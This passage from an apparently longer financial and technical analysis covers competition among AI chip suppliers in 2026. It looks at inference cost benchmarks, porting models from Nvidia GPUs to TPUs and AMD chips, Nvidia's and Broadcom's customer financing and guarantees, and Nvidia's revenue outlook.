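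The cost ranking can change with the workload and speed, even among Nvidia's own chips. The B200 was the cheapest chip for DeepSeek V4 Pro in agent sessions at 50 tokens a second per user. In a test with shorter requests at 200 tokens a second, the B300 was 34% cheaper than the B200, and the GB200 cost nearly three times as much as the B200, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*. The MI355X couldn't reach 200 tokens a second in that test. None of the Nvidia chips for which SemiAnalysis had data could reach that speed in agent sessions.

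On MiniMax M3, Nvidia's ordinary B200 and B300 servers performed better per dollar than its full GB200 and GB300 racks. The racks' fast links are presumably worth paying for only when a model uses them enough.

Developers can also design a model to suit a particular chip. SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel says in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that DeepSeek shaped parts of its models to suit Nvidia's Hopper generation, and that TPUs struggle to run them. Patel also argues that OpenAI and Anthropic suit different hardware because OpenAI's models use a smaller share of their parameters for each token. If so, the cheapest chip for one lab could be a poor choice for the other, and neither would learn much from a test on Qwen or Kimi.

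Software updates can change costs within weeks. According to SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs*, the cost of running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 100 tokens a second per user fell 40% on the MI355X from its 12 October result and 56% on the B300 from its 2 October result, with no change to the chips. Both drops were larger than the TPU's advantage over the B200 in September, so today's rankings are a weak guide for a lab choosing chips for delivery in 2028.

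### Nvidia's position in inference in mid-2026

In June 2026, a few months before the TPU results appeared, *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026) reported that Nvidia's dominance was spreading from training into inference. Nvidia had agreed a deal of roughly $20 billion in December 2025 for Groq, which makes chips for very fast responses.

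Benchmarks support this view. Early in 2026, SemiAnalysis found Nvidia far ahead of AMD when both combined disaggregated serving, 4-bit numbers and other recent methods. In August it published the first AgentX results, from over 1,000 chips, and reported that Nvidia did very well on many leading models and AMD on some. Neither set of tests included Google's TPUs, so they established Nvidia's lead over AMD but not how Nvidia compared with Google.

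Nvidia's newest chips may restore some of its advantage. In August the company said its Vera Rubin rack could process up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the Grace Blackwell rack, at as little as 1/35 of the cost per token, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Delivers Up to 30x Higher Agentic AI Throughput*. Nvidia ran these tests itself on AgentX, and SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* notes that Nvidia had promised to submit results that others could verify.

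Nvidia's *Which accelerator ranks highest for token cost efficiency on independent inference benchmarks* (2026) also claimed a 35-fold reduction for the previous generation, comparing Blackwell Ultra with Hopper. Maximums like these are a poor guide to the average saving because they often come from a speed at which the older system can serve very few users.

A far smaller improvement would make Rubin worth buying. SemiAnalysis estimates that Rubin costs $3.61 per GPU-hour, compared with $2.31 for the GB300, so it would need to produce only 56% more tokens per hour to match the GB300's cost per token. To match the Ironwood TPU, at $1.21, it would need to produce about three times as many tokens per chip.

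Google's next inference chip, TPU 8i, can calculate with 4-bit numbers and has a network designed to reduce delays. Ibarra and colleagues expect it to compete with Rubin. Much of the capacity OpenAI and Anthropic have ordered will use these newer generations rather than the chips tested in the autumn.

### What has to change when a model moves off CUDA

Developers usually write models in PyTorch, a programming framework that runs on many kinds of chip, rather than entirely in CUDA. PyTorch relies on several layers of software beneath it. The table compares the software typically used for open models on Nvidia GPUs with Google's new software for TPUs.

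| Layer | Nvidia GPUs | Google TPUs | How much has to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model code | PyTorch | PyTorch through TorchTPU | Little |
| Serving software | vLLM or SGLang | The same programs with TPU support | Some |
| Compiler, which turns the model into instructions for the chip | Inductor and Triton | XLA | A different compiler |
| Kernels, the routines that do the heaviest calculations | CUDA and Triton | Pallas | Most of the critical ones |
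| Communication between chips | Nvidia's links | Google's own network | New code and tuning |

Google's previous software for running vLLM on TPUs often had to translate PyTorch into JAX, another framework. This caused enough problems that Google developed TorchTPU, which lets PyTorch use a TPU much as it uses a GPU. TorchTPU was still in a private trial in September, and Google planned to release it publicly in October. It saves developers from rewriting most of the model, but they still need kernels designed for TPUs.

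The kernels are hard to carry over because the chips calculate differently. Ironwood multiplies numbers in a grid 256 units wide and fills any unused part with zeros. A common part of a language model, called an attention head, is often 128 numbers wide, so it can use at most half the grid. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss has heads 64 numbers wide, which can use at most a quarter. Nvidia's GPUs work on smaller blocks, so they lose almost no capacity this way.

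Ibarra and colleagues say that moving a model to the TPU takes weeks of tuning if the model's dimensions suit the chip. Otherwise, engineers have to write new kernels before the TPU can match a GPU. In one case, just changing the size of the blocks that the chip processed made a small Qwen model generate almost 50% more tokens a second. A quick port may therefore run correctly but cost far more than it should.

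AMD's GPUs are more like Nvidia's, but they use AMD's own software platform, ROCm. The MI455X also has a completely different instruction set from the MI355X, so AMD has to write and test separate kernels for each. Rubin's instructions are much closer to Blackwell's, which makes the next upgrade easier for Nvidia's customers.

AMD is furthest behind Nvidia in software testing. Developers use automatic tests to keep changes from breaking working software. AMD aimed to run at least 90% as many of vLLM's mandatory tests as Nvidia by its July event, but it fell further behind when managers moved GPUs away from the team, according to Shan and colleagues. Regular tests for the MI455X were also due in July but slipped to October. AMD has less than a tenth as many GPUs as Nvidia for internal software work.

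Ordinary companies also have millions of lines of their own code built on CUDA, which makes it harder for them to switch to rival chips. The Next Web reported that internal Amazon documents once described CUDA as a major obstacle to getting customers to use Amazon's chips. CUDA is a smaller obstacle for OpenAI and Anthropic, which write much of their own serving software and can spread the cost of porting code over billions of dollars of computing.

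### The "three days" claim and AI-written chip software

Cembalest's report is associated with a claim that moving a model to a rival chip took three days. The claim probably comes from a story that Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, told at AMD's July event. Brown said an Anthropic engineer connected Claude to a rack of MI355X GPUs, told it to get the machine working and left for the weekend. The performance of Anthropic's leading model on the rack kept "going up and up and up" until the engineer returned, he said. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said Anthropic had turned down help from AMD's engineers.

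The story is good evidence that an AI agent can do the first part of a port with little supervision, and Anthropic's order for AMD's newer GPUs makes it more credible. But it doesn't show that a lab can replace Nvidia in three days. Brown described inference on a single rack and gave no figures for cost or for speed relative to Nvidia's chips. Anthropic already ran Claude on three other kinds of chip, so its software was probably easier to move than most. The port was also to the MI355X, while Anthropic has ordered the MI455X, so Claude will have to write or adapt kernels for that chip's new instructions.

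Both companies also had reasons to tell the story, since Anthropic sells Claude as a coding agent and AMD wanted to convince other customers that its software was no longer a problem. AMD says the two have since begun a multi-year collaboration to improve ROCm with Claude.

Other companies report similar gains. DeepSeek's founder said that coding agents, together with the company's own programming language, had made AI software much easier to build. AMD may benefit more than most because it has published its compiler and most of its kernels, which gives agents more code to work from.

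To improve a kernel, an agent has to run it on a chip, measure the result and try again, and one engineer may have dozens of agents doing this at once. AMD was already short of GPUs for its human programmers, and the agents have made the shortage worse. Nvidia has more GPUs for this work and uses agents to improve its own software, as it did after the TPU results. Nvidia also says that developers depend more on CUDA's libraries every year. Agents should therefore help rivals catch up on basic support sooner than on performance. OpenAI's search for an engineer to lead its TPU work suggests that people still have a lot to do.

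### Faults from running several kinds of chip

A port can also go wrong in ways that a speed test doesn't catch. In September 2025, Anthropic published an account of three faults that had made some of Claude's answers worse over the previous weeks. One sent requests to servers set up for much longer documents. Another, a configuration error on TPU servers, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

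The third fault was in the XLA compiler. When Claude chose its next token, a fast, approximate routine on TPUs sometimes left out the most likely one. The error appeared only under certain conditions, such as when requests were processed in groups of particular sizes, so engineers struggled to reproduce it. Anthropic switched to an exact routine, which was slightly less efficient.

Anthropic was already using three kinds of chip at the time. The faults overlapped and affected some platforms more than others, which made users' complaints look inconsistent and delayed the diagnosis. A lab that uses only one kind of chip can also have compiler faults, but it has fewer combinations of hardware and software to check.

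This is also a reason to be cautious about the weekend port, since a graph of rising performance would look the same if the chip occasionally chose the wrong token. Anthropic would need to compare answer quality across many kinds of request before it could safely move customers to the new hardware.

Anthropic still seems to think the extra work is worthwhile. *Anthropic's multi-platform AI strategy pressures Nvidia pricing power* (Liang, 2026) links the mix of chips described in Anthropic's S-1 to pressure on Nvidia's prices. That pressure depends on Anthropic keeping Claude working well on rival chips.

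## How chip suppliers finance their own customers

A lab's choice of chip can also depend on who helps pay for it. OpenAI and Anthropic have ordered far more computing than their current revenue can cover, and the neoclouds that serve them must borrow heavily before a new data center earns anything. Chip suppliers help the labs and the neoclouds with cash, shares and guarantees, and usually get orders in return.

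Nvidia finances its customers on the largest scale. Its biggest customers, the hyperscalers, also design their own chips, so Parekh sees Nvidia's support for neoclouds as a way to build up customers that will keep using its chips. Companies other than hyperscalers already provided 45% of Nvidia's data center revenue in the July quarter.

| Form of support | What the customer gains | Who loses if demand falls | How it can steer the choice of chip |
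|---|---|---|---|
| Buying the customer's shares | Cash it need not repay | The supplier, as the shares lose value | Payments can depend on how much capacity the customer installs |
| Warrants on the supplier's shares | The right to buy shares very cheaply | The customer, which earns fewer shares at a lower price | Larger orders earn more shares |
| Lease guarantee | A landlord and lenders willing to build | The supplier, up to a limit | The supplier can require its own chips at the site |
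| Promise to rent unused capacity | A minimum income, paid to the neocloud | The supplier, which pays for idle chips | Only the supplier's chips qualify |
| Loan backing | Cheaper loans from banks and investment firms | The supplier for the part it backs, lenders for the rest | The loans pay for the supplier's chips |

### Shares in the customer

Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. In the same deal, Microsoft promised up to $5 billion and Anthropic committed to spending $30 billion on Azure capacity with Nvidia GPUs. In February 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy $30 billion of OpenAI's shares. Nvidia has put roughly $50 billion into frontier labs in all, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2bn for the second quarter*.

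Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024 and has agreed to add up to $15 billion more in stages. Google's stake includes about $10 billion of shares from its March 2026 agreement.

These investments most directly influence which chips a lab buys when the supplier invests in stages. Amazon ties its $15 billion to Anthropic's progress in adding capacity, much as Nvidia planned to do with its abandoned $100 billion investment in OpenAI.

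Nvidia also buys shares in neoclouds. It has invested or agreed to invest more than $7 billion in them, according to a tally by The Information that Parekh cites. The money helps neoclouds pay the part of a project's cost that lenders won't cover.

A supplier that owns its customers' shares also gains when those shares rise in value. In its filing for the quarter to 26 July, Nvidia reported $7.8 billion of net gains on shares, about 11% of its profit before tax. It held about $96 billion of shares in public and private companies, not all of them customers. If demand for AI fell, Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips and have to write down its investments at the same time.

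### AMD's warrants for OpenAI

A warrant gives its holder the right to buy shares at a fixed price. In an October 2025 agreement, AMD gave OpenAI warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each, or $1.6 million for all of them.

OpenAI earns the shares in stages. It gets the first batch after installing the first gigawatt of AMD's GPUs, and the last only after installing all 6 gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, ending at $600, and OpenAI must meet technical and commercial conditions.

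At $600 a share, the full set of warrants would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion for each gigawatt OpenAI buys. They therefore work like a very large discount that AMD pays in shares rather than cash. AMD's other shareholders bear the cost, because the new shares leave them owning a smaller part of the company. But OpenAI would receive the whole discount only if AMD had become much more valuable.

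OpenAI could sell its AMD shares to help pay for the GPUs. Buying from Nvidia or Broadcom earns it no AMD shares, so it has a reason to complete the AMD order even if another supplier offers a slightly better chip. If demand fell and OpenAI stopped ordering, AMD would lose sales but wouldn't have to pay any rent on others' behalf.

Nvidia, by contrast, received warrants in the July quarter to buy shares of publicly traded companies, and it valued the warrants at $824 million.

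### Guarantees and unused capacity

Data center developers usually borrow against a tenant's promise to pay rent for many years. Lenders may doubt that a young company can keep that promise, so a richer company can offer a backstop, a commitment to cover payments or buy capacity if the tenant cannot. Joe Kaiser of the investment firm Switchyard Partners explained in Gioino's *'That Nvidia guarantee is not worth what it was'* (2026) that Nvidia's written backstop lowers the lender's risk and therefore the interest rate.

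Nvidia's July-quarter filing lists up to $164.5 billion of guarantees and commitments of this kind.

| Nvidia's obligation | Maximum | When Nvidia has to pay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's lease and power payments in Ohio | $105 billion | OpenAI defaults |
| Neoclouds' data center leases | $3.5 billion | A neocloud defaults |
| Computing capacity at neoclouds | $36 billion | Other customers don't use it |
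| Data centers leased for other companies | $20 billion | Nobody takes over the leases |
| Total | $164.5 billion | |

OpenAI's campus in Ohio accounts for 64% of the total, although The Information presented the total as support for neoclouds. Nvidia signed the guarantee for the campus in August, after the quarter ended on 26 July. The total on that date would have been $59.5 billion.

Nvidia's partners have set aside $712 million, enough to cover about a fifth of Nvidia's possible loss on the neoclouds' leases. Nvidia has no such protection for the leases it signed itself. These run for about 15 years from fiscal 2028 or 2029, and Nvidia expects to pass them on to other companies.

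Under the $36 billion commitment, Nvidia agrees to rent some of the capacity of neoclouds that buy its equipment, rather than providing a guarantee against default. The neocloud can take that capacity back and sell it to someone else at a higher price, which reduces what Nvidia owes. If rental income is high enough, Nvidia also receives a share of it.

When Nvidia guarantees a neocloud's rental income, it risks a large loss in return for a chip sale and a modest share of the rent. In August its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that "we get paid twice", Fortune (2026) reported. As an invented example, suppose Nvidia promises a neocloud at least $60 million a year and takes a tenth of any rent above that. Nvidia receives $4 million if customers pay $100 million, but has to make up $40 million if they pay only $20 million.

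In an earlier deal of this type, called Project Osprey, Nvidia agreed to rent back its own chips from CoreWeave for $1.3 billion. Nvidia was CoreWeave's second-largest customer that year.

By the end of October, Nvidia's guarantees alone had risen from $108.5 billion to $118 billion, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). Since the Ohio guarantee is still $105 billion, the others must have grown from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion in three months. Nvidia had paid nothing under any of them by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026).

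Some published totals are much larger because they include Nvidia's obligations to its suppliers. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, put Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. In July, $279 billion of Nvidia's commitments were for supplies and manufacturing capacity, mainly memory and factories. That money helps Nvidia make chips and doesn't finance the companies that buy them.

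### Following the money in Ohio

The PORTS-Pike campus shows how a guarantee can lead to chip sales. SB Energy, the developer, needs money for land, power and buildings. OpenAI will rent the site for 20 years, and SB Energy can show lenders OpenAI's promise to pay rent. Nvidia guarantees part of OpenAI's lease and power payments, up to $105 billion.

In exchange, the site must use only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions. Nvidia's forecast of its sales to OpenAI works out to about $37.5 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, the first 4.25 gigawatts would bring Nvidia about $159 billion. Nvidia keeps roughly 75% of its revenue after production costs, so its gross profit would be close to $120 billion.

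Even if OpenAI defaulted at the worst moment and Nvidia had to pay the full $105 billion, that gross profit would cover the payment, but not Nvidia's research costs and taxes as well. Nvidia may also make further sales if OpenAI replaces the equipment several times over 20 years. The guarantee is therefore a much better deal for Nvidia than its size suggests, provided somebody pays for the equipment.

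The amount at risk will also build up slowly, because each guarantee generally starts with its lease and grows as builders finish the campus in nine phases. If the phases are equal, each adds about $12 billion. The amount then falls over the life of each lease. Nvidia's obligation ends early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating.

Kress said in November that the guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). Nvidia's filing had already linked each guarantee to the start of a lease, although Technopolis News treated this as new. If construction stalls before the lease starts, the developer and its lenders bear the loss.

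### Nvidia's $500 billion programme and Broadcom's backstops

In August 2026 Nvidia announced a plan to raise $500 billion for customers buying its equipment. Its partners are Goldman Sachs, Blackstone, Apollo, KKR, BlackRock and Brookfield (Yang, 2026, *Nvidia vs Broadcom*). Gioino reports that Nvidia may backstop up to $125 billion, or 25% of the total. Outside investors would bear the risk on the rest, so they have a strong reason to check whether a project can repay its loans.

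The $125 billion is separate from the $164.5 billion, and Nvidia did not list it among its guarantees in August. By late October, Nvidia had only about $13 billion of guarantees outside Ohio, so most of the programme was still a plan. If Nvidia backed the full $125 billion on top of its existing guarantees, its maximum exposure would roughly double.

In *Filling In the Gaps in Nvidia’s $500 Billion Financing Pitch*, Campbell interpreted the announcement as a sign that Nvidia wanted to change its role in financing AI. Outside money lets Nvidia support many more purchases than it could with its own cash. But the loans still depend partly on Nvidia's credit, and the company has to persuade investors that used GPUs will hold their value.

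Broadcom's programme with Apollo and Blackstone is for OpenAI and Anthropic, while Nvidia's is meant partly to attract start-ups. Broadcom's first tranche is $35 billion for one gigawatt. At that price, the planned 20 gigawatts would cost $700 billion, more than Nvidia's whole programme.

| | Nvidia | Broadcom |
|---|---|---|
| Planned size | $500 billion | More than 20 gigawatts; $700 billion at the price of the first tranche |
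| Main customers | Start-ups, neoclouds and labs | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Supplier's support | Up to $125 billion | Backstops, with $35 billion of financing closed by September |
| Chips available to re-rent after a default | GPUs that many companies use | TPUs and OpenAI's Jalapeño, with fewer possible users |

Broadcom would probably find a default harder to deal with, especially if it had to find another user for Jalapeño. TPUs would be easier to rent out again, particularly if Google wanted them for itself.

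Borrowing can still be expensive with this kind of support. The notes that cover up to $42 billion of Anthropic's rent for TPUs carry 9% interest, or about $3.8 billion a year on the full amount. That rate is still well below the yield of more than 15% that investors demanded on CoreWeave's bonds in October.

Nvidia also lets customers pay later, sometimes giving those with good credit ratings between 90 days and a year. Tunguz (2026) calculated that the average time Nvidia waited for payment rose from 45 to 60 days in the July quarter, when customers owed it $63 billion. Longer terms can make it easier for customers to order new chips before their old ones have earned much, though a large cloud company is unlikely to default.

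### Nscale's missing money

The neocloud Nscale has a $44.6 billion contract with Anthropic, but as of a November filing still had no binding financing to fulfil it. Nscale cannot pay for the equipment from its existing business, because the contract's yearly value is about 23 times the company's revenue.

Anthropic's promise to pay rent should help Nscale borrow, but lenders usually want the owner to put in some money too. Nscale could raise that money by selling shares to the public. It published plans to do so in September but had not gone ahead by late October, according to Parekh.

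Nvidia is another possible source of funding. The Information's *Nscale, Firmus Deals Hinge on Nvidia Extending Investment Sprint* linked the prospects of Nscale and Firmus, an Australian neocloud, to whether Nvidia would keep investing. If the money doesn't arrive, Anthropic will have to find the capacity elsewhere, though a list of signed contracts would still include all $44.6 billion.

Firmus is even more closely tied to Nvidia. In June, Nvidia agreed to guarantee Firmus's purchase of about $15 billion of server racks containing at least 170,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia had also invested in Firmus's last three funding rounds. In October, Firmus withdrew a planned $5 billion public share sale, then tried to raise at least $2 billion privately. Nvidia was discussing an investment of several hundred million dollars.

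### Huang's resignation and return

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive and left its board on 12 November, and Kress became interim chief executive. Kaiser warned that neoclouds would be at risk if lenders decided Nvidia's guarantees were worth less than they had been a week earlier. Shares in CoreWeave fell about 9% that day and shares in Nebius, another neocloud, fell 16%, but CoreWeave had risen 25% the day before and Nebius had just issued a weak forecast.

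The existing guarantees were contracts with Nvidia, so they remained in force whoever ran the company. Nvidia could also still pay, since it earned $65.3 billion in the October quarter, and less than two quarters of profit at that rate would cover all $118 billion.

Future support was much less certain because much of it depended on decisions Nvidia had yet to make, such as whether to extend its guarantee to another 3.75 gigawatts in Ohio or invest in Firmus again. Kress had reportedly resisted some of Huang's larger deals and helped cut the proposed backstop for OpenAI. As interim chief executive, she promised "a very strong look" at which companies Nvidia would help, but said this was not a change in policy.

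Nandlall (2026), in *Nvidia, post-Huang*, argued that weaker support for neoclouds could shift computing capacity towards hyperscalers. That would help Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, since neoclouds mainly rent out Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia's willingness to give guarantees could therefore affect its share of the labs' future capacity even if its chips remained as competitive as before.

On 17 November the chair of Nvidia's board, Harvey Jones, said the board did not intend to bring Huang back (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). Six days later Nvidia announced that Huang had returned as president, chief executive and board member, effective immediately. Cembalest's report came out during Huang's 11-day absence.

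Huang's return makes a sudden retreat from Nvidia's deals less likely, but it does not remove the doubts lenders had before the resignation. CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN shares had already fallen by 15% to 20% in one week in October, and several smaller companies were struggling to raise money. Nvidia had begun offering credit support for shorter periods in exchange for a smaller share of neoclouds' revenue. Huang may keep Kress's stricter approach if lenders remain nervous.

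### The dispute over circular financing

Critics call these arrangements circular because a supplier's money can come back to it as sales. Nvidia buys shares in a lab, the lab rents computing from a cloud company, and the cloud company buys Nvidia's GPUs. Parekh described this as "a pathway to recognized revenues". Critics worry that orders financed this way make demand look stronger than it is.

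Supplier financing matters more when it covers a larger share of the customer's order. In the November 2025 deal, Nvidia and Microsoft promised Anthropic up to $15 billion, half of the $30 billion it agreed to spend on Azure. That share is large, though it shrank when Anthropic's minimum later rose to $44.9 billion. Nvidia's $30 billion investment in OpenAI is only 5% of the $600 billion in sales Nvidia expects from OpenAI's plans. The guarantees matter more for OpenAI, because the one in Ohio helps make about $159 billion of sales possible without Nvidia paying any cash upfront.

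Nvidia replies that it is helping customers build what they already need. "We're not making loans," Kress told investors in August, and she said independent lenders assess every deal on its merits. Nvidia expects labs to account for about a quarter of its business next year, and Kress argued that it could redirect chips to other customers if a lab changed its plans. On this view, a guarantee speeds up construction by letting a young company borrow on an older company's credit.

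The evidence for real demand is strongest at Anthropic. Its third-quarter revenue more than covered its computing bill, and its heavy spending on short-term computing suggests that it needed capacity faster than suppliers could build it.

OpenAI's case is less convincing, because its planned spending on computing far exceeds its revenue. It is also the customer behind most of Nvidia's guarantees. OpenAI's revenue may grow quickly enough to cover its plans, but until it does, its suppliers are financing forecast demand as well as existing demand.

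Kress has called Nvidia's risk "limited", partly because the company's commitments would not all come due at once. The filing supports this. Nvidia owes at most $9 billion in any fiscal year through 2031 for neocloud capacity and leases it plans to pass on, so a single failed neocloud would do little damage.

A general fall in demand would be more dangerous. Several customers could default together, and Nvidia would struggle to find new users for their chips because everyone would have too many. Rents would fall, so Nvidia would have to pay for more unused capacity just as its sales and investments were shrinking.

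## What the deals mean for Nvidia's sales

Nvidia's sales can grow even if its market share falls, as long as the market grows enough. If its share fell from 83% to 39%, total spending on AI chips would have to reach about 2.13 times its earlier level (83 divided by 39) to keep Nvidia's sales the same. Any growth beyond that would raise them.

This is only an illustration, because the 83% measures revenue from all buyers and the 39% probably measures gigawatts in a few labs' deals, but it shows how fast the market would have to grow. In August 2026, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that capital spending by the five largest hyperscalers should rise from nearly $800 billion in 2026 to $1.3 trillion in 2027, according to FactSet's transcript, *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). At that rate, 63% a year, spending would take about 19 months to reach 2.13 times its starting level.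 Nvidia's sales would shrink only if its share of the whole market fell to 39% in less time.

### Results and guidance

Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the third quarter of fiscal 2027, which ended on 25 October 2026. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion and all other data center customers for $47.5 billion, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of Nvidia's filing. Tunguz's *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (2026) gives the same split. The October 2025 breakdown in the table is calculated from the growth rates.

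| | Quarter to October 2025 | Quarter to July 2026 | Quarter to October 2026 | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | $35.1 billion | $48.7 billion | $60.1 billion | 71% |
| Other data center customers | $16.1 billion | $40.3 billion | $47.5 billion | 195% |
| Products used outside data centers | $5.8 billion | $7.2 billion | $8.2 billion | 42% |
| Total revenue | $57.0 billion | $96.2 billion | $115.8 billion | 103% |
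| Gross margin | 73.4% | 75.0% | 74.8% | |

Hyperscalers provided most of Nvidia's sales growth, which is surprising because they have the most advanced custom chips. In August, Kress expected most of the next quarter's growth to come from other customers, but hyperscalers added $11.4 billion and everyone else added $7.2 billion. In the July quarter, hyperscalers had also spent 11.7% more than analysts expected and other customers 4.1% less, according to S&P Global (2026).

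Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion in the fourth quarter, plus or minus 3%, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. That quarter has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13, so revenue per week would rise only about 4%, after a 20% increase in the third quarter. But Nvidia's forecasts have recently been too low. It expected $108 billion for the third quarter and took in 7% more. The fourth-quarter forecast also assumes no sales of data center processors to China.

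If Nvidia meets its target, its revenue for fiscal 2027 will be about $424 billion. Kerravala reported that in November Nvidia raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028, which roughly matches calendar 2027, from 70% to 75%. That growth would bring revenue to about $740 billion.

For Nvidia's revenue to rise 75% while its share of the whole market fell from 83% to 39% in the same year, the market would have to grow 3.7 times. Hyperscalers' capital spending is due to grow only 1.6 times, so Nvidia evidently expects to keep far more than 39% of the market through 2027.

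### How much of Nvidia's business depends on the labs

The split of Nvidia's sales between hyperscalers and other customers does not show how much demand comes from the labs, because the labs rent most of their chips. GPUs installed for OpenAI count as hyperscaler sales if Microsoft or Oracle installs them, but as sales to other customers if CoreWeave does. Hyperscalers also rent from neoclouds such as CoreWeave when they run short, so some of their demand appears under other customers too.

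Kress gave a more direct estimate in August. She expected about a quarter of Nvidia's business in the next year to come from AI labs that Nvidia helps through investments or guarantees. A quarter of $740 billion is $185 billion. The labs' full share could be higher, since Kress left out labs that don't need this help, such as those inside Google and Meta.

Cembalest's count leads to a similar figure. Nvidia's 39% is probably about 16 gigawatts, and Kress said Nvidia could get about $40 billion in revenue from each gigawatt of its newest system, Vera Rubin. At that rate, the 16 gigawatts would be worth $640 billion, or $160 billion a year if spread evenly over four years. That is 22% of the revenue Nvidia expects in fiscal 2028.

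If data centers keep their present share of Nvidia's revenue, the company will sell about $690 billion of data center equipment in fiscal 2028. At $40 billion per gigawatt, that is around 17 gigawatts in one year, slightly more than Cembalest counts for Nvidia over several years. Most of Nvidia's sales would therefore come from buyers outside his count.

Amazon is one of those buyers, although it also rents Nvidia GPUs to OpenAI and Anthropic. Kress said it plans to install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by the middle of 2028. This is one of Nvidia's largest known orders, even though Amazon has its own Trainium chips. If the GPUs are all Rubin, they will need 6 to 7 gigawatts.

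Demand from ordinary companies is much smaller. Carmakers bought about $8 billion of Nvidia equipment for their own sites in the year to July, and financial, manufacturing and health care companies together bought $7 billion. The $15 billion total for the year is about a sixth of Nvidia's data center revenue in the July quarter alone. Sales for government-backed projects, mainly through regional neoclouds, are growing faster. They more than tripled in a year, but Kress gave no dollar figure.

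Neoclouds probably account for much of the $47.5 billion. Kress expected them to have 8 gigawatts installed by the end of 2026, up from about 3 a year earlier. Some of that growth depends on OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among their largest tenants. The non-hyperscale half of Nvidia's business therefore depends on the labs more than it appears to.

A collapse in the labs' orders would hurt Nvidia but would not end its growth. If the labs that Nvidia supports bought nothing in fiscal 2028 and nobody else bought the chips instead, revenue would be about $556 billion, 31% more than in fiscal 2027. This estimate leaves out any effect on other customers, but a collapse in demand at OpenAI would surely make hyperscalers more cautious.

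### More revenue from each gigawatt

Nvidia also earns more from each gigawatt than it used to. Kress put the revenue opportunity per gigawatt at about $18 billion for the Hopper generation, $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin. At those rates, Nvidia's share of the gigawatts could fall from 83% to 37% between Hopper and Vera Rubin without reducing its revenue, even if the total number of gigawatts did not grow.

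The $40 billion is a best case because it includes ordinary processors, several kinds of networking equipment and the fast inference chips that Nvidia developed through its Groq deal. A customer that buys its networking equipment elsewhere will pay Nvidia less. Still, Nvidia's forecast for OpenAI works out to about $37.5 billion per gigawatt, so $40 billion seems realistic for a site that uses mostly Nvidia equipment.

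The same trend gives labs a reason to buy chips elsewhere. Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on the August call that the cost of a complete gigawatt of data center capacity had risen from about $30 billion five years earlier to $60 billion. Nvidia's equipment would make up two-thirds of the new figure, so a lab that wants to cut the cost of a data center has to start with the chips.

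The labs' choice of other suppliers cost Nvidia up to $720 billion in orders, close to a full year of its expected revenue. This estimate assumes that Nvidia would have won 83% of the 41-gigawatt total, or about 34 gigawatts instead of 16, and values the missing 18 gigawatts at $40 billion each. It is an upper limit because Anthropic never bought 83% of its computing from Nvidia, the labs could not have afforded as many gigawatts at Nvidia's prices, and Nvidia could not have supplied them all quickly.

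### Chips sold and chips on order

Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* estimates how much computing capacity each chip designer shipped in the last quarter of 2025. It covers the same five designers as Epoch AI's main sales data and uses the same unit, the H100-equivalent. The table compares the designers' shares in Voronoi's estimates with Cembalest's figures.

| Designer | Computing capacity shipped, fourth quarter of 2025 | Labs' contracted capacity, November 2026 |
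|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 65.5% | 39% |
| Google (TPU) | 21.6% | 16% |
| AMD | 5.0% | 15% |
| Amazon (Trainium) | 4.9% | 6% |
| Huawei | 2.9% | none listed |
| Broadcom's other custom chips | not counted | 24% |

Nvidia's 65.5% share of new shipments nearly matches its share of all the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI put at over 66%. Its share of capacity was therefore changing little at that point.

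AMD and Broadcom account for almost all of the gap between the two columns. Google's share of the labs' contracts is lower than its share of shipments, partly because Google also uses TPUs for its own products. Amazon's shares are nearly equal. AMD's contracted share is three times its share of shipments, and the Broadcom category, probably OpenAI's Jalapeño, had no shipments in 2025. Nvidia's 39% therefore depends heavily on two suppliers that haven't yet delivered most of what the labs ordered.

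Different units also explain some of the gap. A gigawatt of Nvidia's GB200 chips has about 60% more computing power than a gigawatt of Trainium2. If the same were true of every rival chip, Nvidia's 39% of the gigawatts would be 51% of the computing power. Nvidia's actual share of the computing power is probably between 39% and 51%.

All of these shares are uncertain. According to Epoch AI, most companies do not disclose exact chip sales, and Nvidia has given the most useful figures. Epoch AI estimates the number of Nvidia and AMD chips from the companies' revenue. Its ownership data also omits custom chips made by Meta and Microsoft, but it says those two companies make far fewer than Google and Amazon do.

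Shipments of Google's TPUs have grown quickly since then. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. The number of chips rose 65% from the second quarter, but their total computing power doubled because Google was moving to more powerful TPUs.

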